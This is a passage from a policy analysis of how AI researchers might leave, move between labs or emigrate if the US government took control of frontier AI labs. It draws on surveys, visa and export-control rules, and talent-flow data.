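A survey of biomedical researchers that same month had a better sample. Its organizers were already studying how 2,466 US laboratories were managed, and they contacted more than 13,000 of the doctoral students and postdocs taking part in that study, according to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* (2026). They asked how likely people were to stay in the United States and how they would have answered six months earlier. The share expecting to leave rose from 7% to 28%, according to the American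 Institute of Physics (AIP). Because respondents gave both answers in March, some may have remembered being more settled than they were.

These surveys are most relevant to a scenario in which the government takes over every American frontier lab. Federal research cuts affect every American university, so a scientist gains little by moving from one to another. A researcher who wanted to leave a nationalized lab would likewise gain little by moving to another American lab. But moving abroad would be harder for a frontier AI researcher, who needs an employer with enormous computing power, than for a biologist, who can often find a suitable laboratory in Canada or Finland.

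The evidence on what scientists did next is patchy, but it suggests that far fewer than 75% left. *After Trump's reelection, these U.S. scientists found jobs in the U.K.* (WVPE, 2026) reports that they submitted nearly a third more applications for jobs abroad in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. In a later survey of 1,000 researchers with funding from the National Institutes of Health, 13% said their labs had lost people to other countries, according to the think tank ITIF (2026). The share of researchers who left could be much smaller than the share of labs that lost someone. If every lab had ten members and 13% of labs lost one each, 1.3% of researchers would have left. *Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts* (KSAT, 2026) reports that there was still no way to measure the national total in October 2026, although new physics PhDs had left in 2025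 at the highest rate in 30 years.

### How many carry out their plans

A few studies have checked people's emigration plans against what they later did. *Expectations’ predictive power regarding international return and onward migration of immigrants* (Özer, Remund and colleagues, 2025) used a 2015 survey that asked 4,158 immigrants in the Netherlands, "Where do you think you will be in 5 years?" The researchers then followed them through the Dutch population register until 2020. Only 27% of those who had expected to return to their country of origin did so. The table includes the earlier studies with which the paper compares this result.

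| Who the researchers followed | Stated plan | Share who carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants in the Netherlands | Return to country of origin within five years | 27% |
| Immigrants in the Netherlands | Move to a third country within five years | 10% |
| Native-born Dutch residents | Emigrate within five years | 34% |
| Migrants in Sweden | Leave Sweden | 10% within five years |
| Newly arrived, highly skilled migrants | Leave within two years | Over 80% |

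*Explaining emigration intentions and behaviour in the Netherlands 2005-2010* (Van Dalen and Henkens, 2013) found that 34% of Dutch residents who intended to emigrate did so within five years. If the 75% of *Nature* respondents who were considering a move emigrated at the same rate, about a quarter of all respondents would leave within five years (0.75 × 0.34). The true figure is probably much lower, because considering a move is a weaker commitment than intending one.

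Emigrating takes more than telling a survey that one would leave. Megan Peters, a cognitive scientist whom WVPE interviewed, did move to London. A professor at University College London knew of a suitable vacancy, Peters accepted a pay cut, and her partner, an aerospace engineer, could find work there too.

The highly skilled migrants are the important exception, because more than four in five of them left as planned. They also resemble foreign researchers at a frontier lab more closely than the other groups do. They had recently arrived and were describing plans for the next two years, which may explain much of the difference. A lab researcher who says "I'm leaving next summer" is therefore much more likely to go than one who says they might move someday.

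Surveys also miss people who leave without having planned to. In the Dutch study, 4% of those who had expected to stay returned to their country of origin anyway. Far more people had expected to stay than to return, so this 4% accounted for about 117 returns, compared with 53 among people who had expected to return. A takeover could change many plans at once, so even an accurate survey of what lab staff intend today might miss most of the people who would leave.

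Tighter rules can also keep people where they are. Özer and colleagues describe a study of migrants in Europe from Senegal and the Democratic Republic of Congo, in which many who had planned to go home stayed because of restrictive visa policies and worsening conditions at home. Under citizens-only control, a foreign researcher who lost access to frontier work but could still live in California might also stay if they would have little chance of getting back in after leaving.

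## Legal and practical limits on leaving

US employers, including the government, have almost no legal way to make a researcher stay in a job. Courts don't order people to keep working under an ordinary employment contract. People don't need the government's permission to go abroad either, although the State Department can revoke a citizen's passport if their activities there threaten serious damage to national security. The law mostly limits where researchers can work next, what they can tell new colleagues and, if they are foreign, how long they can remain in the country.

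### Joining a rival or founding a company

California voids nearly all non-compete agreements, which bar people from working for a competitor after they leave, so a researcher at a San Francisco lab can resign on Friday and start at a rival on Monday. The main exception covers people who sell a business, so founders who sold their shares to the government might have to accept a non-compete.

California's ban on non-compete agreements is state law, so Congress could override it, for example by requiring anyone who leaves a national AI project to wait a year before joining a competitor. Google DeepMind's London staff don't have this protection, because English courts enforce non-compete agreements that they consider reasonable.

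Trade-secret law is more of an obstacle. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The unpublished details of how a lab trains its models would usually qualify. Someone who takes those details to a new employer risks a lawsuit and, for deliberate theft, up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if they meant to benefit a foreign government. But under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge can't bar someone from taking a job. The judge can restrict what they do there only if there is evidence, beyond the fact that they know a secret, that they are likely to misuse it.

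In practice, researchers can still take a lot of useful knowledge with them. A researcher who remembers that an expensive training method failed can steer a new team away from it without copying any files, and the old lab would struggle to prove it. A takeover might make people more cautious, though, because the government that decides whom to prosecute would then own, or at least control, the lab's secrets.

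If the government controlled all the frontier labs, researchers who wanted to keep doing frontier work in the United States would also need computing power, which the government might be able to monopolize. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how it might do this under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control how companies distribute materials, services and facilities, and compel them to accept contracts for national defense. Officials could therefore order the large cloud companies to supply the state project first. If the project took enough of the country's AI chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, even without a ban.

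Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Redwood Research adds that the sections of the Act that would have allowed the government to seize private property have expired, so officials would have to rely on compulsory contracts. Taking the chips would also be difficult in practice, because companies use many of the same chips to train models and to run them for customers. Taking all of them would shut down services that much of the economy uses, but taking only what the government's own project needed might leave enough for a competitor.

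Even a complete government monopoly on frontier training would leave many American AI jobs open, because robotics companies and start-ups that adapt existing models need far fewer chips. The monopoly would mainly affect people who cared more about working at the frontier than about staying in the country.

### Staying in the country without the job

Researchers on H-1B or O-1 visas, unlike citizens and permanent residents, have limited time to choose their next job, because their right to be in the country depends on the employer that petitioned for them. Shen (2026) sets out the current rule on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*. When the job ends, the worker and their family can stay for up to 60 consecutive days or until their authorized stay runs out, whichever is sooner. They can use this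 grace period once in each authorized stay, it doesn't entitle them to work, and officials can shorten or cancel it. It also applies to people who resign, according to ETV Bharat's *US Proposes New Rule To Scrap 60-Day Grace Period For H-1B Workers* (2026).

According to National Law Review, foreign researchers can stay beyond the 60 days if, within that period, they apply for permanent residence or another immigration status, or a new employer petitions for them. An H-1B holder can start the new job as soon as the employer files the petition, but an O-1 holder has to wait for approval. A rival lab with experienced immigration lawyers could manage either. Founding a company would be harder for a foreign researcher, because the company would have to exist and be ready to sponsor its founder within about two months.

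In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed abolishing the 60-day grace period. Foreign workers would lose their status the day after their job ended, according to Mondaq's *DHS Proposes Eliminating The 60-Day Grace Period For Foreign Workers*. The public comment period closed on November 10, and El Cronista's *Foreign workers who lose their jobs in the U.S.* reports that DHS had not yet published a final rule. National Law Review's *DHS Seeks to Roll Back Grace Period for H-1B, Other Employment-Based Nonimmigrants* predicts that some workers would have to leave the country and wait abroad for a new employer's petition and readmission.

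At present a foreign researcher can resign in protest and then look for another American job. Under the proposal they would need to find the new job first, so fewer would probably resign immediately. Those who resigned without one, and anyone the lab dismissed, would have to look for their next job from outside the United States. As a result, fewer researchers might leave the lab, but a larger share of those who left might settle abroad.

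The $100,000 H-1B fee applied to workers coming from outside the country, not to people in H-1B status who changed employers, according to National Law Review, so it is less of an obstacle for researchers already at a lab. It also isn't in force. A Massachusetts judge struck it down in June 2026, and National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* reports that a California judge blocked it again on September 30. The fee could return, because the government has appealed both rulings and a judge in Washington, D.C., had earlier upheld it.

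DHS has separately proposed a fee of $103,265 in *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), but only for petitions that count toward the annual cap on new H-1B workers. Someone already counted toward the cap can usually move to a rival without being counted again. The proposal was not in effect on December 4 either, according to Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026).

The $100,000 fee would matter much more if the government won its appeals and abolished the grace period. A researcher who lost their job would then have to leave the country, and an American employer that wanted to bring them back might owe $100,000 if their visa had expired. A frontier lab would probably pay that for a good researcher, but a three-person start-up might not.

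Permanent residence removes the deadline, but getting it often depends on an employer. Many applications require the Labor Department to certify that no qualified American is available for the job. Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* reports that by October 2026 the department had suspended this process for eight companies, including Microsoft, citing a federal investigation. Researchers with outstanding records can apply on their own behalf without certification, but those born in China or India may wait years because the law limits how many green cards go to each country. The government might offer faster green cards to keep foreign staff at a controlled lab, but anyone who received one could then resign without worrying about a visa.

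### Taking knowledge abroad

Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods, and they can apply while a researcher is still working at a US lab. Under the deemed-export rule, a lab that gives controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States is treated as having exported it to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The rule exempts green-card holders and refugees, according to *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs most US export controls.

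Under the deemed export rule, a company can employ a foreigner who has permission to work but may need a license before showing them particular technology, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*. The government could therefore restrict a lab's work to citizens without ordering any dismissals, by requiring licenses for foreign staff and then refusing to issue them. Those people would still be employed but unable to do their jobs. The June 2026 order against Anthropic required licenses even for the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

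Each deemed-export license covers one person, who must certify in writing that they will get any required authorization before passing on the licensed technology. Each year the company reports whether that person still works there and, if they have left, where they went if it knows. If the government required these licenses at all the frontier labs, it would get a fairly good record of where departing foreign researchers went, which nobody has now.

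US citizens don't need an export license to learn about controlled technology, but they can break the law by sharing it without one, whether in conversation or by email. An American could need a license before describing a controlled training method to a foreign colleague in London. The controls don't cover published work or fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and share. Researchers can take everything in the published literature to a new country, but not necessarily the unpublished details that make them valuable to another lab.

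It is also unclear how far these rules apply to AI. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it unsettled whether an AI company exports anything when a foreigner prompts its model and gets a reply. An explanation of how to train the model fits the usual meaning of technology better, but the government would still have to place that particular know-how under export controls.

If the government classified the lab's research, the secrecy rules would be stricter. People who receive a security clearance sign a nondisclosure agreement that lasts for life unless the government releases them from it. They can change employers or move abroad, but they can't share classified information with a new employer. Researchers who wanted to keep publishing, or to stay useful to other labs, would have a reason to resign before signing. Most foreign researchers wouldn't face that choice, because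 the government normally gives clearances only to citizens.

### Working for a Chinese lab

In October 2022 the United States restricted the work its people could do for China's chip industry, as well as what its companies could sell to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required US persons, including citizens and green-card holders, to get a license before supporting the development or production of certain chips in China. The license requirement took effect on October 12, five days after the bureau issued the rule.

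Companies reacted almost at once. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers, and the Chinese equipment maker Naura told its American engineers to stop development work. Gerald Yin, founder of another Chinese equipment maker, AMEC, was a US citizen at the time. He kept his job, and AMEC's 2024 annual report listed him as a Chinese national. There is no good count of how many people resigned, moved or changed citizenship, so these cases don't show how common each response was.

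The law firm ArentFox Schiff wrote in *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* that the new export controls would make engineering work for Chinese chip and supercomputer companies very difficult or impossible for US persons. The current text, in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, is narrower, covering people who approve, deliver or service particular items for advanced chip production but not those who do clerical work. It also exempts people who work for companies based in the United States or in listed friendly countries, unless Chinese owners hold a majority.

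The chip provisions would not stop an American from training language models for a company in Beijing, but an older part of the same regulation might if the work helped Chinese military intelligence. That part forbids unlicensed support for certain weapons programs and for military-intelligence users in China, and it defines support to include any "employment you know may assist or benefit" them.

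The Commerce Department could extend these restrictions to AI research quickly. The regulation already lets it notify US persons, individually or in a published notice, that they need a license for an activity because it could involve forbidden support. Officials can give individual notice orally if they follow it with written notice within two working days, so the department could telephone a researcher who had accepted a job in China. To cover everyone, it could amend the regulation to list new activities, such as helping to train models above a certain size for companies based in China.

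The department justified the chip rule by arguing that advanced chips could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and it could make a similar argument about advanced AI. Someone who wanted to work on a Chinese shopping assistant could respond in court that the connection to weapons was too remote. If the department also copied the exemption for friendly countries, the new rule would let Americans join labs in Canada or Britain but not Chinese ones, so it would affect where researchers went more than how many left.

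Such a rule would bind people differently depending on their status. The regulation's definition of a US person also includes anyone physically in the United States. A Justice Department rule with a similar definition (*United States person or U.S. person*, Code of Federal Regulations) includes the example of a citizen of a "country of concern" who counts as a US person while in the United States. The table assumes that the government has extended the regulation to AI research.

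| | US citizen | Green-card holder | Former visa-holder abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a license to work on AI for a Chinese lab | Yes, anywhere | Yes, until they give up residence | Generally no |
| Lab may have needed a license to show them controlled technology | No | No | Yes |
| May need a license to pass on controlled US technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can return to a US job without a new petition | Yes | Usually | No |

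Combining such a rule with citizens-only control has a serious weakness. A Chinese researcher on a visa would lose access to frontier work and then the right to stay in the country, and the US-persons rule would stop applying once the researcher left. The government would have dismissed the people most likely to move to China while keeping the power to stop only the others. Technology controls would still apply to what the Chinese researcher knew, but to enforce them the government would have to find out what the researcher had told people in China.

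### A company, twenty people and one person

Redwood Research argues that a whole frontier company could not escape US control by moving abroad. To become independent, it would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its trained models. Taking controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them, and the president can tighten export controls without going to Congress. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier company would need to move millions. The company couldn't easily replace its chips, because the United States could threaten to cut off any manufacturer that supplied it.

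The president could also declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, which almost any relocation would involve. A company would lose a huge amount of progress if it left its models behind, but taking them would be illegal. Redwood Research thinks the expertise of the company's employees alone probably wouldn't be enough to compete with the labs that stayed.

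Individuals avoid most of these problems, and Redwood Research accepts that the measures probably wouldn't stop them from leaving with their own money. One researcher, or a group of twenty, could join a foreign lab that already has chips without needing to move any. But twenty people who wanted to found a frontier lab abroad would need thousands of chips, and a US government determined to stop them could pressure their suppliers in much the same way.

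On paper, a president who declared an emergency could freeze a Canadian researcher's savings more easily than a US citizen's. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the president power mainly over property with a foreign interest, which a citizen's own savings normally don't have. Citizens who gave up their nationality to escape a US-persons rule could face a large tax bill, because the government taxes wealthy people who renounce as if they had sold all their assets. The bill would be especially large for early Anthropic employees, who paid almost nothing for shares now worth millions.

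Redwood Research's claim about expertise is the hardest to apply to small groups, though it may be right that memory alone wouldn't let a relocated company match the American labs. A foreign lab that was a year behind could benefit from one well-informed person, particularly if some techniques take only ten minutes to explain, as lab researchers told Harris and Harris. Twenty people could bring much more, because specialists in data, training and computing infrastructure could fill the gaps in each other's knowledge.

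A single resignation would attract little attention, but twenty in one week would alarm the lab and possibly the government, which could send individual notices to those heading for China. Hundreds of people couldn't plan a company's relocation in secret. A manager who recruited colleagues before resigning could also be sued for breaching the duty of loyalty employees owe their employer. A careful team would probably leave one or two at a time over several months, though some members might change their minds along the way.

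Redwood Research also expects that the government could block a company from leaving sooner than it could nationalize one, because blocking a departure doesn't require a vote in Congress. Individual researchers could still leave during that period, which gives those who expect a takeover another reason to go early.

### A Canadian researcher resigns

Suppose a Canadian citizen works on training methods at a controlled lab in San Francisco. She has an H-1B visa valid for another year and no green card, and her last day at work is January 15, 2027. The lab notifies the immigration authorities. If the current rules still apply and officials don't shorten her grace period, she can stay until March 16. If DHS has abolished the grace period by then, she loses her status on January 16.

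If the government controls only one lab, the easiest move for a researcher there on an H-1B visa is to a private rival. She can start work the day the rival files a petition, and neither H-1B fee applies because she is changing employers inside the country. She can use her general skills, but not her old lab's files or secrets. If the government controls all the frontier labs, a robotics company could hire her on the same terms, though she would have to give up frontier research.

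A Canadian researcher can go home without either government's permission. She might later return on TN status, a work permit for Canadian and Mexican professionals that has no annual cap, if an American employer offered her a job in one of the listed professions. Leaving is therefore less risky for her than for an Indian colleague, who can't use TN status.

After leaving the US lab, a foreign researcher without a green card could work for a lab in Toronto on anything that didn't use her old employer's trade secrets or require an American export license. If the old lab had needed a license to show her its methods, she would still be bound by the statement she signed. A lab in Beijing could hire her too. Even if the US government had extended the US-persons rule to AI, the rule would no longer cover her once she left the country, although an American colleague would need a license to take the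 same job. Prosecutors could still charge her if she gave the Chinese lab stolen secrets or controlled technology, and Canada might impose its own restrictions.

Her place of birth could also matter. If she had grown up in Shanghai and later become Canadian, the Commerce Department's rules would treat her as Canadian. But the separate rules for military technology count every country where a person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residence, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. If the government put the lab's work under those rules, she could lose access to it along with the Chinese nationals, before she had thought of resigning.

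## Moves between US labs and into start-ups

The law rarely stops researchers from joining a competitor, so their recent moves show fairly well where they prefer to work. Most of those who leave a frontier lab seem to choose another large AI company. Zeki Data, a British data firm, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

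Three rivals took 60% of the leavers, and Nolan gives no breakdown of the other 40%. The figures are grouped by employer rather than country, so they include people who moved from one London office to another. Other data suggest that few US workers leave the country when they change jobs. Nearly 6% of those who switched jobs in 2025 moved to a job abroad, up from just under 3% in 2021, according to the European think tank interface.

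### Ordinary turnover

Some researchers would leave in any year, so a forecast of the exit rate after a takeover needs a baseline. The latest retention figures covering several labs are in SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), which gives the share of each lab's employees, in all kinds of jobs, who were still there two years after joining. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) doesn't update these figures, but it reports attrition of about 9% among engineers at 12 large technology companies.

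The table shows yearly exit rates, calculated from the two-year figures by assuming that people leave at a steady pace. It also shows how many people each company hired for every one it lost, according to SignalFire (as reported by OODA Loop) and Zeki.

| Company | Still there after two years | Implied yearly exit rate | Hired per person lost (SignalFire) | Hired per person lost (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
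| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 2.7 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 1.2 (all of Google) | 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 2.1 | 3 |

The two hiring ratios for Anthropic differ by a factor of eight. SignalFire counted engineers and Zeki counted a narrower group of researchers and advanced engineers, in different periods, but the gap is still large. The ratios are also a weaker measure of loyalty than they seem, because they rise with hiring even if the share of staff who leave stays the same. A lab of 1,000 people that loses 50 of them has a ratio of 22 if it hires 1,100 people and 2 if it hires 100.

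SignalFire is a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and advertises its talent data as a benefit to the companies it backs. Zeki is a data business, so both firms gain from publishing striking numbers. SignalFire's retention figures rely on LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not update, especially if they have stopped working.

Even so, the figures give a rough baseline. At the three frontier labs' rates, a lab with 1,000 researchers would lose about 110 to 180 in an ordinary year. Many of the first hundred resignations after a takeover might therefore have happened anyway. Anthropic's rate in late 2026 is probably lower than 11%, given how much unvested stock its staff would forfeit by leaving.

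### The pull of large firms

Two studies with much larger data sets show AI workers gathering at a small number of big companies. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a database of about 535 million employment records. They classed a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. For each year from 2010 to 2022, they counted how many people left an AI-related job at one company for a job at another in the same region (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia).

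The 10% of companies that hired the most AI workers received 73% of all moves in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. A US company that had already recruited twice as many AI workers as a competitor could expect to recruit slightly more than twice as many new ones. For other jobs, the same lead in past hiring predicted slightly less than twice as many new recruits.

Li and colleagues ranked companies with PageRank, which gives a company more credit for recruits from companies that are themselves popular destinations. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple led the US ranking in 2022. On average, only 73% of the US companies in the top tenth one year were still there the next, compared with 91% for workers outside AI. This history suggests that if the government took over the most attractive employer, AI workers would gather at another big company rather than scatter, though not necessarily at the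 one now ranked second.

The study covers only publicly listed companies, which excludes OpenAI, Anthropic, start-ups and universities. Its list of terms also includes "fraud detection", "semiconductor" and "virtual reality", so many of the people it follows have never trained a large model.

Published researchers are more like the people a takeover would affect. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026), Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues linked academic papers to US Census employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. After 2017, the share of university AI researchers under 40 moving each year to a large, established firm (at least 20 years old, with at least 1,000 employees) rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. The share moving to all other firms stayed at 2.6%.

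Part of that rise may come from how "established" was defined, since Google turned 20 in 2018 and OpenAI and Anthropic were still too young to count. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) also found a major shift to top technology firms, in data on 150,000 computer science researchers from 2005 to 2020.

Pay is one obvious reason researchers leave universities for industry. The best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.9 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, against $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in universities. Akcigit and colleagues also found that researchers who moved to industry published about 65% fewer papers a year than similar researchers who moved between universities. About 70% of those who left academia stayed in industry over the next five years, so a sizable minority may have gone back.

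### Why well-known researchers moved in 2026

In June 2026, Google lost two famous researchers within a day of each other. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon joined him. Nolan reports that by August, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left Google DeepMind.

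Researchers often follow colleagues, which makes the number of departures hard to predict. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, says that people who leave DeepMind to start companies bring some of their friends. An estimate that treats 100 researchers as making 100 separate decisions could therefore be badly wrong, because dozens of them might follow a few respected people. This also applies to moves abroad.

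Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that rivals such as Meta and Microsoft offered a lot of cash, and that OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before a stock market listing. Anthropic can no longer do this because it listed in November. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* adds that some researchers expect AI to automate more of their work and want to sell their expertise while it is scarce. These researchers are unlikely to spend a year or two at a university waiting out a takeover.

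Researchers also told Axios that they cared about computing power, influence over what their lab builds, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. A government that controlled a lab could preserve its computing power and might increase it. Researchers' influence and freedom would be harder to preserve, since the government would presumably take control to decide what the lab builds.

DeepMind has recently had a mild version of this problem. Google reorganized the lab around improving and selling Gemini, and in 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun reviewing research papers more strictly and delaying some by six months. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". By Zeki's figures, for each person it lost, DeepMind hired about 12 in the second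 quarter of 2023 and about two in the third quarter of 2026.

The new priorities probably explain only part of that fall, because rivals were also bidding harder for the same people. But the case is a useful comparison for soft nationalization, which could look much the same from outside. An existing owner changed the lab's purpose, and staff responded by leaving over several years, mostly for competitors, while DeepMind still hired more people than it lost.

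Few moves have had a political motive. Several Google employees have publicly said they resigned over the company's April 2026 deal to let the Pentagon use its technology, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). They may be the closest precedent for people who would resign in protest at a takeover, but there are too few of them to predict where such people would go.

### Leaving to found a company

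Other senior researchers have founded companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence in London and raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering.

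Alphabet is a founding investor in the new venture and will supply its cloud computing, according to Fortune (2026), although Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* calls the venture independent. If even Google's chief scientist relies on Google for computing, less famous founders would probably need a large company's help too. A government that controlled Google could decide whether the company keeps providing that computing.

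Several founders of Thinking Machines Lab left within a year or so, even though they had money and reputation. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded the company in February 2025 and brought about 20 former OpenAI employees with her, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*. That July it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion. The table shows the moves of the four co-founders who had left by July 2026.

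| Co-founder | Left | Next employer |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Late 2025 | Meta |
| Barret Zoph | January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Luke Metz | January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Lilian Weng | July 2026 | OpenAI, reportedly |

All four returned to former employers. Sam Schoenholz, another early member of the team, also returned to OpenAI in January. Weng said that being a co-founder was damaging her health and that she wanted a more focused job.

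Safe Superintelligence had a similar loss in 2025, when its co-founder and chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta, which had tried and failed to buy the company. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, had helped to found the start-up in 2024, and investors valued it at $32 billion before it had released a product. H Company, which former DeepMind employees founded in France in 2023, has also lost three of its five co-founders, who cited "operational differences".

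*Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) suggests several reasons why new labs struggle to keep people. They can't pay many employees the cash salaries that large companies offer, and their stock is riskier. They may have trouble getting enough AI chips because suppliers put established labs, which buy far more, first. Some have been vague about what they intend to sell. A former OpenAI researcher who knew people at Thinking Machines, Murati's startup, thought the January departures there were mainly about money.

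Higher pay would matter less to the researchers who became rich when Anthropic listed, so they might stay at a start-up longer than Murati's colleagues did. But they would still need chips, and even $50 million would be far too little to pay for a frontier training run.

Some start-ups do last. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has become the most popular destination for people leaving DeepMind. News coverage also exaggerates the failures, because reporters are more likely to write about a co-founder who quits than one who stays. Still, these cases suggest that many researchers who left a controlled lab for a start-up would move again. A count taken three months after a takeover could show far more people at start-ups than one taken two years later.

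### If the government controlled one lab

All the moves described above took place in a free market, where researchers could compare offers and their employers could make counteroffers. Researchers usually left a few at a time, and companies were often recruiting them by name. A takeover might prompt hundreds of people to look for work in the same month, including many whom no competitor had tried to hire. The 60% who went from DeepMind to three rivals are therefore only a starting point for forecasting where researchers would go if the government took control of one lab.

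Rival labs could probably absorb the researchers who moved to them. Suppose a controlled lab had 2,000 researchers and 30% of them left within a year. If 60% of those 600 people were split evenly among three rivals, each would need to hire 120. Anthropic added around 200 employees a month across all roles between the end of 2024 and September 2026. At that rate, it could have hired 120 researchers in a couple of months, even if only a third to a half of its new jobs were technical.

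Rivals might hesitate to hire a controlled lab's researchers for legal reasons. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly trying to extract confidential information from people it was considering hiring. A controlled lab could bring a similar case against a company that hired many of its staff. A rival that depended on federal contracts might also prefer not to annoy the government, though it would be giving up some of the best researchers available.

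Where researchers went would also depend on which lab the government took over. SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Some of that imbalance reflects Anthropic's youth and rapid growth. But if the government took over Anthropic, many of its staff would be choosing among employers they had already left or turned down. More of them might start companies or stop working than if the government took over DeepMind, whose staff already move to Anthropic in large numbers.

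### If the government controlled every lab

If the government took control of all the labs, the private rivals that hired most of the people who left DeepMind would no longer be an option. Many researchers who would have joined them might stay where they were rather than spread out among the remaining employers.

Researchers' options would depend heavily on how the government defined a frontier lab. Officials might exclude Meta, which has trailed the leading labs but hired 21% of the people who left DeepMind. If Meta, Microsoft and other large companies stayed out of government control, researchers could work for employers that pay well and have plenty of chips. They might then try to build frontier models there, which would give the government a reason to take over those companies too.

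Smaller firms would also be hiring. Robotics and AI for science would be natural choices, since both are growing even at DeepMind. Start-ups might keep their staff longer, because the companies that hired back Murati's co-founders would belong to the state or answer to it. But investors gave Thinking Machines $2 billion in the hope that it would become a leading AI company or be bought by one. They would probably offer much less if the government was likely to take over any start-up that succeeded.

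Employers outside the technology industry already compete for AI workers. Li and colleagues ranked JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors in the US top ten. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI researchers over 45 who left universities tended to go into health care. These jobs are plausible for someone who wants to stay in the country and can accept ordinary machine learning work, but few people at a frontier lab are there to do that kind of work.

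Universities would appeal most to researchers who wanted to publish, particularly if the government classified the labs' research. The pay cut that has put off most researchers wouldn't matter to those who were already rich, but universities lack the computing power for frontier work. Non-profit groups that test AI models or study their safety would suit some researchers who had resigned on principle. But these groups are small, and those that need access to frontier models would depend on the government for it.

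Nobody has a good count of how many AI researchers retire early. The Census-linked data record wages from US employers, so a researcher who stops working and one who moves to Toronto both disappear from the payroll. LinkedIn data may list retirees at their old lab for years. If many wealthy researchers stopped working after a takeover, these sources could miss them or make them look like emigrants.

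### If only citizens could do frontier work

Foreign researchers shut out of frontier work would have much the same options within the US as researchers would if the government controlled all the frontier labs. Those on visas would probably do better at a large company that has non-frontier work than at a start-up.

Citizens would have no new reason to leave, and many might move to the labs. To replace the people they had lost, the labs would probably recruit American researchers from universities, start-ups and Meta's less advanced projects. They might struggle to find enough. Akcigit and colleagues found that only 45% of AI researchers in US industry from 2011 to 2021 were born in the United States, down from 51% in the previous decade. Naturalized citizens would add to the supply, but every lab would be competing for the same smaller group. Some start-ups could lose their American staff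 to the labs just as foreign researchers came to them looking for work.

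## Counts of AI researchers moving between countries

The main sources on how many AI researchers emigrate are counts of AI workers by country, since records of job changes inside the United States can't show this. The counts measure stocks (the number of people in a country at a given time), flows (the number who arrive or leave over a period), or net flows (arrivals minus departures). The most useful figure for forecasting where a lab's staff would go is the flow of people out of the United States, broken down by destination, but most published figures are stocks or net flows.

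### Conference authors in 2019 and 2022

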